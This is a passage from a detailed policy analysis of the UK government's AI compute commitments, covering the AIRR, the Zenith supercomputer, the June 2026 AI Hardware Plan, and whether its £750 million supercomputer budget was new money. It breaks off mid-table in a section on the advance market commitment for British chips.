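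At the end of July 2026, a month after the last of these start dates, DSIT still described the cloud service as something to be introduced. Meanwhile, the government had begun a small trial. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) gave small and medium-sized firms one week in July to apply for up to £400,000 of cloud credits each. It aimed to select about 20 projects, by ballot if far too many firms applied. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre in Daresbury, would distribute the credits and lend software engineers to firms that needed help. The trial would award at most £8 million in credits, around 3% of the value of the planned contract. DSIT wanted to use the trial to learn how cloud compute should work in the AIRR, although its first notice had treated that question as largely settled ten months earlier.

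### What the government counted as done in January 2026

Starmer marked the Action Plan's first anniversary by saying the government had "moved decisively from ambition to delivery". According to DSIT's progress report of 29 January, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers had met 38 of the 50 commitments. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as head of DSIT, launched an online dashboard to track them. But she said Britain "shouldn’t try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

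A count of this kind is a poor measure of progress on computers, because many of Clifford's recommendations asked for a strategy, a process or an agreement, which the government could deliver without building anything. On public compute, DSIT pointed to Isambard-AI, the money "earmarked" for the cloud, and an expansion at Cambridge that it had announced three days earlier. Only Isambard-AI was running, and the Conservatives had ordered it in 2023.

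DSIT nevertheless listed Isambard-AI as evidence that it was "already making good" on the twentyfold expansion. In an infographic published with the report, DSIT put Britain's AI computing capacity at 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The increase gave researchers new capacity they could use, but the roadmap had taken 21 exaflops as the starting point for the expansion, so Isambard-AI cannot also count as progress beyond it. Starmer similarly blurred the budget when he wrote that £2 billion would pay for the twentyfold expansion, because that sum included the Edinburgh machine, which is outside the AIRR.

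| Pledge | Announced | Target date at the time | Position in late January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer to double the AIRR | January 2025 | Site and suppliers in 2025 | Not among the compute achievements that DSIT listed |
| National supercomputer at Edinburgh | June 2025 | Early 2027 | Money allocated, construction not begun |
| AIRR cloud | July 2025 | Contract award in March 2026 | Talks with possible suppliers |
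| Sixfold expansion at Cambridge | January 2026 | Spring 2026 | Announced that week |

A year after the Action Plan, researchers had no working machine funded by the 2025 pledges. Such a wait is not unusual for large computers, and the Spending Review was only seven months old. The delay to the doubling machine is harder to excuse because DSIT had set its own deadline for choosing a site.

### Zenith and the sixfold expansion of Cambridge

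The Cambridge project moved much faster. In the UK government press release *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, published on 26 January 2026, ministers promised £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity at the university sixfold by that spring. The upgrade would use Dell servers with AMD's MI355X chips, a recent rival to Nvidia's AI chips.

The government carried out the sixfold expansion by adding a second supercomputer, Zenith, rather than enlarging or replacing Dawn. The university launched Zenith in June. University of Cambridge's *Dawn*, a web page for prospective users, describes Zenith and Dawn as two supercomputers that both belong to the AIRR. They have chips from different makers, and Zenith has its own login and software. The headline had suggested a bigger Dawn, and Dell said in the release that the chips would go "into the DAWN supercomputer". National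 Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* called Zenith "the upgraded version" of Dawn, which wrongly suggests that the old machine had gone.

Zenith also serves a second programme, the National Compute Resource, through which UKRI funds computers for research in general. The university asks Zenith's users to credit two grants, one from this programme and one from the AIRR. This fits the January press release, in which ministers mentioned a new machine for the National Compute Resource alongside the AIRR expansion. Capacity's *AMD powers 41% of new Top500 systems* (2026) reports that two Cambridge systems, 67th and 68th in the June 2026 ranking of the world's fastest computers, are part of Zenith. Both rank above Dawn. Perhaps each grant paid for one of them, but neither the university nor the government has confirmed this.

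Whether capacity rose sixfold is difficult to check. BeBeez's *Cambridge University launches £36m Zenith supercomputer* (2026), a reprint of a DCD article, noted at the launch that the machine's precise specifications were still secret. The university has since published the contents of a single server, which holds eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, enough to load a very large model without splitting it between servers. Calculating the machine's total capacity also requires the number of servers. The promise was ambiguous too. If AIRR capacity at Cambridge was to be six times Dawn's, and Dawn kept running, Zenith needed to add only five times Dawn's capacity. And if part of Zenith belongs to the other programme, AIRR users do not get all of it.

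Whether Zenith launched on time depends on what counts as its launch. James Frith, a DSIT minister, and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, attended a ceremony in early June, which was arguably still spring. Some scientists were already using the machine by then. The University of Cambridge reported that a group forecasting Arctic sea ice had improved its model by retraining it on Zenith. Most researchers had to wait. An August version of the university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* gave that month as the start of early access and warned that the machine was "not yet available for projects". By November the university had removed the warning and was directing applicants to DSIT and UKRI. Ordinary projects therefore got access between a few months and half a year later than ministers had promised, a much shorter delay than Isambard-AI's.

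Zenith's AMD chips are the third make in the AIRR, which gives it some protection if one manufacturer raises prices or runs short, but they also create extra work for researchers. According to the university's guide, programs written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use, generally run on Zenith unchanged, but lower-level programs need AMD's own tools. One common way of spreading a PyTorch job over several servers did not yet work.

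Zenith is also too small to be the machine that DSIT promised in January 2025. Dawn supplied at most about 2 AI exaflops in 2024, because the national total was only 2. Six times that is 12, so the Cambridge expansion would have added around 10 exaflops to the AIRR's 21, roughly half of what doubling required. The AIRR still needed a much larger computer, and Starmer announced one at London Tech Week in June 2026, the same week as the ceremony in Cambridge.

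## What the June 2026 plan commits

The computer that Starmer announced accounts for about two thirds of the money in the AI Hardware Plan. Most of the rest would go towards helping British firms design and test chips, training engineers for those firms, and buying shares in them. DSIT put the total at "over £1.1 billion" but did not show how it reached that figure.

### The sums behind the £1.1 billion

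DSIT priced five items: £750 million for the supercomputer, £120 million for hardware innovation, £18 million for hardware security, £80 million for skills, and up to £150 million from the government-owned British Business Bank for a new venture capital fund. Together these come to up to £1,118 million, which is close to the published total, though this breakdown is a reconstruction and not an official one.

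It is easy to overcount the plan's £1.1 billion total. The plan separately lists the £400 million that DSIT offers for specialised chips, although this is part of the £750 million. It also lists the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which will invest in chip firms too but cannot be part of the total. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the press release that accompanied the plan, also mentions Edinburgh's £750 million, but describes it as "in addition to" the £1.1 billion.

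DSIT called the £1.1 billion total "public and private investment", although all five sums are public money. The private part is presumably whatever Playground Global, the Silicon Valley firm that will run the venture fund, raises from other investors. DSIT hoped the bank's stake would attract such money but gave no figure for it. If the total includes private money, DSIT must have left some of the listed public sums out of it.

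The bank's £150 million also differs from the other commitments because it would be an investment. The bank would buy a share in a fund and hope to get its money back with a profit, whereas a research grant or a supercomputer is spending. It would be the bank's largest ever fund investment. The UK government said the deal still depended on "completion of due diligence and legal negotiations", so in June it was still unsigned.

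According to the UK government, only £45 million of the £80 million for skills was new. The £80 million consists of £48 million for a semiconductor skills programme, £12 million for a doctoral training centre in chip design, and £20 million to support 500 more PhD students. The doctoral centre and the PhD support were both new and account for £32 million of the new money, which leaves £13 million for the skills programme. The programme's other £35 million must therefore be older money. Without it, the plan's five items would total £1,083 million, which is less than DSIT's figure of "over £1.1 billion".

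The £120 million for innovation is meant to take companies from a feasibility study to a working prototype, a stage when hardware firms often run out of money. At least £20 million of it goes to the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies can test new chips on real AI tasks. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that funds risky research, had already put £50 million into the lab. The £18 million for security supports research into problems such as memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or overwrite data it should not be able to reach. DSIT wants to build on CHERI, a British technology that puts protection against these flaws into the processor.

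### A computer with several kinds of chip

DSIT described the supercomputer only briefly in the plan. It gave most of the details in July, when it invited organisations to host the machine.

In that notice, DSIT envisaged a "spine" of hardware from an established manufacturer for general-purpose AI work, including training models. Several modules of chips specialised for inference would attach to it. The machine would also have advanced storage and networking, and software to make the parts work together. DSIT might later add a module containing a quantum computer, which might one day solve certain problems much faster than ordinary chips.

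The case for mixing chips comes from how a language model produces an answer. The model first reads the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and suits a GPU well. It then writes the answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory again. Its arithmetic circuits can spend much of that time waiting. Designers of inference chips try to shorten the wait, for example by keeping the numbers closer to the circuits that use them. Such a chip may be much faster or use less electricity when writing answers, but it may be poor at training or unable to do it at all, so the spine would still be needed for a lot of work.

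DSIT particularly wants the machine to handle "agentic workflows", in which an AI system carries out a long task in many steps. A system looking for a new battery material might read hundreds of papers, propose a compound, run a program to estimate its properties and try again. Each step needs a different mix of computing work, so the software layer would have to send each step's work to suitable chips and move data between them.

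This software may well be the hardest part to get right. Every new chip comes with its own programming tools, and Cambridge's experience with Zenith suggests that even an established manufacturer's tools can have gaps. DSIT cited Callosum, a London start-up that develops ways to run AI models across different types of chip, as an example of this technology. It did not say that Callosum would supply the software, and its published budget does not include a separate sum for it. DSIT does seem aware of the difficulty, since it asked possible hosts to explain how they would install, test and integrate unproven hardware, and how they had solved technical problems with suppliers before.

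### What the £750 million has to pay for

After the £150 million for novel inference chips and the £250 million for other specialised hardware, DSIT has £350 million left for the spine, the data centre and its associated infrastructure, which could be tight. A new data centre commonly costs around £10 million per megawatt (MW), excluding chips, and DSIT wants between 20 and 30MW. At that rough rate, a new building would use up £200 million to £300 million and leave only £50 million to £150 million for the spine. By comparison, Isambard-AI cost £225 million. A host that already had a suitable building and a large grid connection could save much of the data centre cost. DSIT and the host have yet to agree who pays for the data centre, so the balance may change.

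The £750 million is for building the system. Running costs and any quantum module might get separate funding, and DSIT asked possible hosts to estimate annual electricity and staff costs. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that drew 20 to 30MW all year would cost £35 million to £53 million. Actual consumption would be somewhat lower because computers rarely run at full power all the time, but over five years the electricity bill could still reach a quarter of the construction budget.

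Edinburgh's £750 million has to cover more than the new AIRR machine's funding does. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) describes it as the estimated cost of building and operating the next national supercomputer, including contingency. According to Universities Scotland, many suppliers at first assumed that all of the money was for the computer, but it also has to pay for electricity, staff and the last parts of the data centre. The AIRR machine may therefore cost considerably more than Edinburgh's over its lifetime, even though the two have the same headline price.

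### Two opening dates

Ministers said in June that the supercomputer would be among the most advanced in the world "when deployed in 2030". The press repeated the date, as Stan (2026) did in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* on the technology site The Next Web.

Less than six weeks later, the DSIT notice set out two phases. The first should go live in early 2028, use up to 10MW, and contain the novel inference chips and some additional AIRR capacity. The full service should follow in the 2029/30 financial year (April 2029 to March 2030) and bring the total to between 20 and 30MW.

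The two accounts are compatible only if the machine is finished in the last three months of the 2029–30 financial year, because the first nine fall in 2029. The 2030 date also leaves out the first phase, which could be available to researchers about two years earlier. If that phase used its full 10MW, it would account for between a third and a half of the whole machine's electrical power. Power is a poor guide to computing capacity, though, because inference chips differ so much in efficiency and the later ones should be better.

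Building in phases also lets DSIT delay some of its choices. Chips improve quickly, so a machine ordered entirely in 2026 would already be ageing when it opened in 2030. DSIT said it would adapt the requirements as technology and needs changed. But the government can reduce or drop the second phase more easily than the first. The £250 million for further specialised hardware, which is larger than the order for novel chips, is all in the second phase.

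### The search for a host

According to BTW Media, a small trade site, DSIT opened the search on 17 July 2026. Organisations had until 10 August to reply. Andy Burnham became prime minister around the same time. By 26 July, he had combined chips, drones and AI in one industrial strategy, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026). The search continued under Burnham, and DSIT held a briefing for possible hosts on 27 July.

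Few organisations could apply. The lead organisation had to be eligible for UKRI funding and show DSIT that it had already run large, expensive computing services at a national level. Edinburgh, Bristol and Cambridge clearly qualify, and a handful of others might. DSIT justified the limit by saying that the host would have to support difficult research as well as house the machine, and that public investment in land and power should leave the country with lasting assets. The host would run the site, but the government would decide who could use the computer.

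DSIT planned to judge hosts on electricity, space, cooling, security, experience, cost and the benefit to the rest of the country, including how national facilities are spread between regions. Regional spread might count against a site that already has a big machine, while experience would count in its favour. DSIT did not publish weights for these criteria.

The questions suggest that the project was at an early stage. Applicants had 250 words to explain how they would supply the power, and DSIT accepted that they might not have firm answers. They had until December 2028 to obtain the required security certificates, even though the first phase was due to open early that year. Either DSIT expected to run the first phase under a temporary arrangement, or it had not yet reconciled the two dates.

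The August deadline was only for expressions of interest. DSIT would study them, ask some organisations for more information and perhaps invite a shortlist to apply in a further round. The science secretary would then choose a winner. That decision now presumably belongs to Jonathan Reynolds, who leads the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

By early December 2026, little more than a year before the new machine's first phase was due to open in early 2028, the government had not announced a host. Bristol took about 22 months from being selected as a host to opening the full Isambard-AI, even with prefabricated modules. The first phase of the new machine could still open on time if it went into an existing building with spare power, or if it started very small, as Isambard-AI did. A new building would probably take too long.

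### How far each part had got

On paper, the whole machine is funded. On 11 June, three days after the plan came out, DSIT's most senior official, Emran Mian, told MPs that the department was "funded to deliver" the AIRR in the current Spending Review period, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Mian put that investment at more than £1 billion. This gives little assurance about running costs, because the full service would open in the last year for which the Treasury has set investment budgets, and most of the electricity bills would come later.

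Only the order for novel chips had gone further. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade valued the contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai at £146.8 million in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), which leaves £3.2 million of the £150 million unallocated. There was no public sign that the £250 million purchase had begun, but it was not yet late because it is for the second phase.

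| Part of the plan | Sum | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inference chips | £150m | Contracts worth £146.8m announced |
| Further specialised hardware | £250m | Funded, no sign of a purchase |
| Spine, data centre and infrastructure | £350m | Funded, no host announced |
| Hardware innovation | £120m | Test lab running, money for its expansion announced |
| Hardware security | £18m | New laboratory announced |
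| Skills | £80m | Students receiving bursaries |
| British Business Bank's stake in the venture fund | Up to £150m | Announced, no completed deal reported |

Researchers could not yet use any part of the £750 million machine. The two programmes already running, the test lab and the bursaries, had started before June.

### The £300 million that ministers called "delivered"

On 8 December, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government had delivered more than £300 million of investment in advanced computing hardware in six months. The Cabinet Office listed the actions taken under headings such as "Buying British" and "Training British", but the list doesn't add up to a stated total. EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026) also noted that there was no line-by-line account.

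A rough reconstruction from the published figures gives a total of about £283 million of public money, even if every pound counts as delivered. That includes £146.8 million for the contracts, £48 million for the skills programme, £35 million for research funding calls, £25 million for the expanded test lab, £18 million for the security programme and £9.8 million for a small computer at Durham University. The government could have passed £300 million by adding Amazon's offer of up to £25 million in cloud credits for British chip designers, or the state's investments in chip companies.

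The state's Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in August (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). It then invested in Fractile together with the British Business Bank (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). The Cabinet Office did not say how much the investments were worth. Both companies also won contracts for the supercomputer, so the state is now their customer as well as a shareholder.

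These items are at very different stages. The contracts for novel chips require the hardware to meet preset technical requirements before payment, so the Treasury probably still holds much of the £146.8 million. The research funding call invites scientists to apply for money. Amazon's credits are a private company's offer of free computing time. The investments and bursaries are the most likely to include money already paid out.

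Some of it also dates from before the plan. The Cabinet Office counted 700 students with bursaries, which equals the 300 places DSIT had funded for 2025–26 plus the 400 it planned for 2026–27. If the number comes from there, the first 300 students had their bursaries before the six months began. Callosum appears among the companies the state had backed, although DSIT had already described it in the June plan as the Sovereign AI Fund's first investment. About £35 million of the £48 million for skills appears to be the older money in that programme.

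The AIRR Foundry in Durham is a specialist computer on which British firms can show their hardware to customers and investors. The Cabinet Office announced it separately from the £750 million supercomputer, so the Foundry's location does not mean that Durham will also host the supercomputer.

Narayan could fairly have said that the government had committed most of the £300 million. The £146.8 million in contracts is a substantial new obligation, made within six months of the plan. But "delivered" suggests that companies have the money or researchers have the machines, and the published figures do not show how much of the £300 million meets either test.

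## The view that the plan continues existing promises, and whether its money is new

The simplest reading of the AI Hardware Plan is that ministers were carrying out what they had promised in 2025. On this view, the £750 million supercomputer is the next stage in expanding the AIRR, and the main news in June 2026 was what kind of machine the money would buy. There is a strong case that the programme continues the earlier promises. The evidence that its money was also part of them is good but indirect, because ministers called the £750 million new although DSIT had tentatively planned about the same sum for the AIRR eleven months earlier.

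### The next part of the AIRR

DSIT described the computer as a continuation from the start. In its July notice to possible hosts, DSIT wrote that the Prime Minister had announced it would "continue the AIRR expansion programme" by investing in the machine. The UK government said the computer would join Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith in the AIRR. The plan openly builds on Clifford's Action Plan and the Compute Roadmap. DSIT intends to share out the computer's time under the AIRR's existing policy, so a university chemist or a small firm would probably apply for it much as they do now.

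Even the June 2026 computer's unusual mixture of chips had a precedent in DSIT's Compute Roadmap. DSIT had promised to reserve part of the AIRR's capacity for novel chips and software, and to balance machines for training with machines for inference. It had also planned to start adding quantum computers and other new kinds of hardware to public machines from 2027.

The programme also outlasted the Prime Minister who announced it. When the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the first chip contracts in December, five months into Burnham's government, the heads of Fractile and Lumai both said their hardware would go to the AIRR.

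The plan also continues a separate policy of supporting semiconductor firms. Kendall introduced it as an evolution in how the government provides that support, and most of the money for skills and innovation belongs to that policy. DSIT has not said whether the new computer is the one it promised in January 2025, which was meant to double the AIRR. If it is, the project is at least a year behind, because DSIT was supposed to choose a site during 2025; if it isn't, DSIT has dropped the earlier promise without saying so.

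### Two stages of spending in the Compute Roadmap

At the end of the roadmap, DSIT set out when it expected to spend its £2 billion. About £1 billion would be spent in a stage starting in 2025, with up to £750 million for Edinburgh and about £250 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Up to £1 billion more would follow in a stage starting in 2027, including about £750 million for "further AIRR expansion projects". The two AIRR sums add up to the £1 billion that Starmer promised at London Tech Week in June 2025.

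The heterogeneous supercomputer also costs £750 million, and its timetable fits the later stage. DSIT wants part of it running in early 2028 and the rest in the 2029–30 financial year, and had expected annual AIRR spending to pass £300 million in 2029. If this is the same money, Starmer announced most of it at the same event in consecutive years.

The match between the two figures proves little by itself, because the same round numbers recur in British compute policy. Edinburgh's budget is also £750 million. DSIT has given the same figure, £250 million, for the AIRR's cloud contract and for the second order of specialised chips for the new computer. Salmon also gives £250 million as the investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn, for which ministers had budgeted £300 million.

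It seems unlikely that the roadmap's first £250 million was the cost of those two machines, which the government had largely paid for by then, though Salmon's figure also raises that possibility. DSIT described its £2 billion as building on Isambard-AI and Dawn, and it priced the AIRR expansion at over £1 billion. Without the first £250 million, the timetable would contain only £750 million for that expansion.

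Adding up the AIRR's projects gives better evidence. The cloud contract is worth £250 million, and Zenith's £36 million also came through the AIRR programme, according to techUK's *UK AI Innovation boost as government invests £36m into making Cambridge supercomputer* (2026). With the £750 million machine, the total is £1,036 million, which closely matches "over £1 billion". If the £750 million came on top of the 2025 money, DSIT would still have had around £700 million for the AIRR in June 2026, with no announced project to spend it on and less than four years left to spend it. It would be odd for DSIT not to mention such a sum when launching a plan for AI hardware, though it could have been holding the money in reserve.

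By the same calculation, the AIRR appears to have little money left for anything else before 2030. If so, any extra money for the new computer's running costs or a quantum module would have to come from another part of the department's budget or from the Treasury.

### What the government told Parliament

In a written answer on 25 June 2025, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Lord Vallance said that the £1 billion came out of the more than £2 billion that the Spending Review had given to Clifford's plan. Starmer's announcement and the Spending Review therefore concerned the same money, even though he spoke a few days before Rachel Reeves published the review.

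Vallance's £2 billion was the settlement for AI policy. The following month, DSIT used "up to £2 billion" for a public computing budget in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Publication of the UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). That budget covered the AIRR, a network of supercomputing centres and the Edinburgh machine, which is for general science. The two packages probably overlap, with the AIRR's £1 billion in both, so adding them together would count that £1 billion twice.

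There is no equally direct answer for the £750 million. The best evidence is that the government's stated totals hardly changed around the time of the plan. On 27 April 2026, six weeks before the plan came out, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was investing up to £2 billion in public computing until 2030 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That money was for Edinburgh and the twentyfold expansion of the AIRR.

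In the plan, DSIT still gave the AIRR's funding as over £1 billion, although it could have claimed £1.75 billion if the £750 million were additional. This is not conclusive, because DSIT was summarising the 2025 roadmap and might not have updated the figure. The totals for compute are also imprecise, as the UK government wrote of "over £2 billion" in January 2026 and Narayan was saying "up to" that amount by April. Such imprecise wording could obscure a change of a few tens of millions of pounds, but hardly one of £750 million.

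DSIT's annual request to Parliament for money, known as the Main Estimate, is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In the memorandum for 2026–27, DSIT asked for a capital budget of £15,209 million, which was £38.9 million less than the Spending Review had given it for that year. The memorandum shows no sign of a large addition from the Treasury. But it compares budgets for one year only, and most of the payments for the new computer will come later. Even £300 million a year would be about 2% of DSIT's capital budget, so small cuts elsewhere could hide a rise in AIRR money.

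None of these statements explicitly links the £750 million to the 2025 settlement. But together with the combined cost of the AIRR's projects, they make it likely that the funding for the new computer is the second stage of an existing budget, perhaps with some money moved between years.

### Who called the money new

Some of the disagreement is about the word "new", which can mean either that ministers had not announced the sum before or that the Treasury had added it to a department's budget. A reader who sees the word in a press release will probably assume both.

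The government used the word "new" in two ways on the day of the launch. DSIT's plan promised "a new £750m heterogeneous AI supercomputer", and the government's press release offered "£750 million for new national AI supercomputer" near the top. Both phrases are accurate wherever the money came from, because nobody had announced this machine before. Further down, the release promised "New £750 million for a national AI supercomputer", which describes the money itself as new, a claim the earlier budget does not support.

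Officials showed in the same release that they could make this distinction, by separating £45 million of new support for skills from the full £80 million. They also called the £400 million for specialised chips "a significant increase on previous plans", but did not say that the budget for the whole computer had grown. This could be read as a tacit admission that the £750 million was unchanged and DSIT had only divided it differently.

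News organisations mostly followed the government in presenting the money as new. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) reported a "new £1.1 billion" plan and said it built on a £400 million commitment to buy chips, but Starmer had made that commitment only hours earlier and the £1.1 billion already included it. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* also treated the money as new, and described the week's announcements as the government's most concentrated burst of technology investment so far. The doubts it raised concerned the 2030 opening date and the risk that commercial machines would overtake the computer before then. Neither report compared the £750 million with the roadmap.

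No one prominent seems to have supported the opposite charge, that ministers had repackaged old money. This is a little surprising, since opposition parties in Britain make that accusation after almost every Budget. One reason may be that DSIT had listed the earlier figure as a sum for unnamed "projects" in a timetable at the back of a long document, so critics had no earlier headline to find.

The Treasury was clearer in the autumn about whether money was new. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026), published on 24 October, promised "an additional £60 million" for the Sovereign AI Fund and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The word "additional" shows that both already had budgets.

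### How much the smaller sums grew

The rest of the plan contains more money that ministers had not announced before. The table compares each part with the government's earlier promises. The £35 million for skills is inferred from the published totals.

| Part of the plan | Promised earlier | June 2026 | Newly announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR supercomputer | About £750m for AIRR expansion | £750m | Probably nothing |
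| Hardware innovation | No earlier sum given | £120m | £120m |
| Hardware security | No earlier sum given | £18m | £18m |
| Skills | £35m | £80m | £45m |
| British Business Bank's stake in the venture fund | No earlier sum given | Up to £150m | Up to £150m |

The innovation money has one clear predecessor, ARIA's £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, to which DSIT added £20 million. In December the Cabinet Office raised that contribution to £25 million, bringing the lab's funding to £75 million. ARIA's share was separate from the £120 million, so the plan's total does not include this older money.

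The existing semiconductor skills programme appears to have grown by a little over a third, to £48 million. The main change for students is that the number of undergraduate bursaries is due to rise from 300 in 2025–26 to 500 in 2027–28.

The Sovereign AI Fund appears in the plan with the same £500 million it received in the 2025 Spending Review. The fund grew only when the Treasury added £60 million in October. Other measures reused existing institutions. DSIT shortened the name of a state-backed technology centre for compound semiconductors and gave it a new focus on AI hardware. It also offered chip firms help from UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, through products the agency already had.

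If the computer's whole £750 million budget dates from 2025, the plan contained about £333 million of newly announced public money, or 30% of its listed sums. The highest plausible figure is about £983 million, which assumes that the computer's budget was new except for £100 million that DSIT had previously promised for novel chips, as it acknowledged in the plan. The sum of the AIRR's projects and the government's unchanged totals make the lower figure more likely.

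Even the £333 million may not have required more money from the Treasury. DSIT could have taken the £120 million for innovation from a general research budget that the Spending Review had already set, and the British Business Bank may be investing capital it already held. The money would still be new to the companies that receive it, but it would leave less for other uses, and DSIT has not said which ones.

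### What a second announcement can change

Announcing the same money twice can mislead people about how much there is. Someone who counted the £750 million as new would think that the AIRR's expansion had £1.75 billion and that public computing, including Edinburgh, had £2.5 billion. Both totals would be about £750 million too high. But the June announcement also went beyond the roadmap in some ways.

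In July 2025, the £750 million was listed in a timetable as money for "expansion projects", with no machine, site or supplier named. That was too vague for a university to prepare a building or for a chip firm to use with investors. A year later, DSIT had divided the money between three kinds of purchase, given the computer's power needs and opening dates, and asked organisations to offer sites. The Advanced Market Commitment was more specific still, because it required a technical specification that companies could design for. The government will buy hardware from the three firms that won the contracts if it meets that specification.

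In 2023, ministers named an exascale computer and its host city before they could show that the money was in DSIT's budget. This time the budget came first. That is a better order, and it is the most persuasive part of the case that the plan continues existing promises, since a minister who wanted to cancel this computer could not easily claim that it had never been funded.

Choosing one machine also concentrates the risk of delay. The roadmap had left room for several projects, which could have opened at different sites, so that a failure at one didn't have to affect the others. The new computer will take more than 70% of the roughly £1 billion for the AIRR's expansion, so a late building or grid connection at a single site could hold up most of the expansion.

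The computer's business case is the document most likely to show where the money came from. The Treasury's standard method requires a department to include a financial case showing which budget will pay in each year and whether it needs extra funds. If DSIT published those yearly figures alongside the AIRR's allocation from the 2025 Spending Review, anyone could see how much of the £750 million was already in that allocation. Departments seldom publish business cases in full, but an MP could get most of the answer by asking in a written question whether the £750 million is part of the "over £1 billion" that Vallance described in June 2025.

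## The view that the plan changes the purpose of public compute

Even if all £750 million was already in DSIT's budget, the department now wanted the money to build an industry as well as serve scientists. Ministers had promised the earlier AIRR machines to researchers who needed computing time, and for that purpose it hardly mattered that nearly all the chips were American. In June 2026 DSIT set aside £400 million of the new computer's budget for specialised chips, hoping that young British firms would win much of it.

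Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) described the whole £1.1 billion as money for chip firms, although £350 million of it is for a data centre and hardware from established suppliers. The purpose of public compute changed more gradually than this description suggests. DSIT had adopted the aim of supporting industry by November 2025, and the June plan mainly gave that aim a much larger share of the budget.

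### The ministers' case

The day before the launch, *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that Liz Kendall would announce "strategic purchases" of semiconductor equipment to keep British companies from leaving for the United States.

DSIT argued in the plan that a new chip can be proven only in a real system, and that many British firms would never get beyond a prototype without a credible early customer. The public supercomputer would be that customer. DSIT expected the firms to earn most of their money later, from private data centres in Britain and abroad whose owners had seen the chips work.

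Ministers also wanted to depend less on the few large companies that dominate the market. Speaking about the chip firm OLIX, Kanishka Narayan said countries that build chips "will build leverage". Kendall added that other countries too often make the money from British inventions, a complaint British politicians have made for decades.

The UK government expected the world market for AI chips to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and calculated that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue (about £37 billion at the exchange rate of the time) and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. The 5% share is an ambition, not a forecast. A study that DSIT published on the same day put the British semiconductor sector's revenue at £10.6 billion in 2024/25 and expected about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth was high. AI chips alone would have to earn more than twice that higher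 figure for the entire sector. The $1 trillion estimate is also uncertain, because DSIT's plan gave roughly the same figure for all semiconductors in 2030, and AI chips are only part of that market.

### What DSIT had already planned for new chips

The idea of using public computers to help new suppliers dates back at least to Ghahramani's panel in 2023, and Matt Clifford's Action Plan applied it more directly to chips. In a June 2025 House of Lords exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer noted that Clifford had recommended advance market commitments and asked whether the government's new Sovereign AI Unit could offer them.

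A month later, the Compute Roadmap promised AIRR capacity for novel chips. DSIT has since summarised one of the roadmap's ambitions as using Britain's computing as a "pull-through mechanism" for innovative technology, meaning a source of demand that draws new products onto the market. But according to the UK Parliament record, ministers presented the roadmap mostly as infrastructure for science and public services when they laid it before Parliament.

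DSIT backed the idea in November 2025 with an offer of up to £100 million for new AI chips. Narayan (2025) told the Lords science committee in a letter, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, that the goal was to see British chips "deployed alongside established vendors". DSIT was therefore already pursuing industrial policy seven months before the Hardware Plan.

The share of the new computer's budget is the best measure of what changed in June. The £100 million is about 13% of that budget, and the £400 million is 53%. More than half of what DSIT spends on building the machine will therefore go to the kind of hardware that British start-ups hope to sell.

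British firms may not get all of the money. Raconteur pointed out in June that ministers said only that they "want" to see British-designed chips in the computer, and that DSIT had not guaranteed to spend the money on them. The three contracts announced in December, which cover the first £150 million, all went to British firms. The other £250 million is for "additional specialised hardware", and an American maker of inference chips could win some or all of it.

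DSIT also did not change the computer's intended users. The industrial aim affects how DSIT chooses the equipment, which may affect how useful the computer is to those users.

### How the Advance Market Commitment works

A chip start-up has to spend most of its money before it can sell anything. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) explains that it must design the chip, write software for it and pay a factory to produce it before a customer can try it in a working data centre. Investors want to see customers, who want to see a finished product first.

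The AMC is meant to remove part of that risk. Suppose investors think a chip has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, a 50% chance of finding a first buyer. The chance of any revenue is then 25%. A binding order for working chips raises that to 50%, without making the chip more likely to work. The firm may then be able to raise money it could not have raised before.

The buyer first sets technical requirements and promises to buy hardware that meets them. The UK government wanted hardware that outperforms the state of the art. Firms then develop their products at their own expense. Narayan told the Lords committee that the government would buy chips "once companies reach" the required performance. The successful hardware goes into the AIRR, where the firms can learn from a wide range of users.

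Smyth and Heikkilä (2025), in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, reported that Kendall's department had modelled the promise on Britain's purchase of Covid vaccines. The comparison is useful but makes the chip scheme look slightly better than it is. In 2020 the government paid some vaccine makers in advance and accepted that it might lose the money, whereas the chip firms have to finance the work themselves. In a textbook AMC, any firm that meets the specification can also sell, but DSIT has committed nearly all of the £150 million to three named firms. A fourth with a better chip in 2027 would have to compete for the later £250 million.

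The table shows who would bear the loss if payment depends entirely on performance.

| Outcome | Firm and its investors | Government | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
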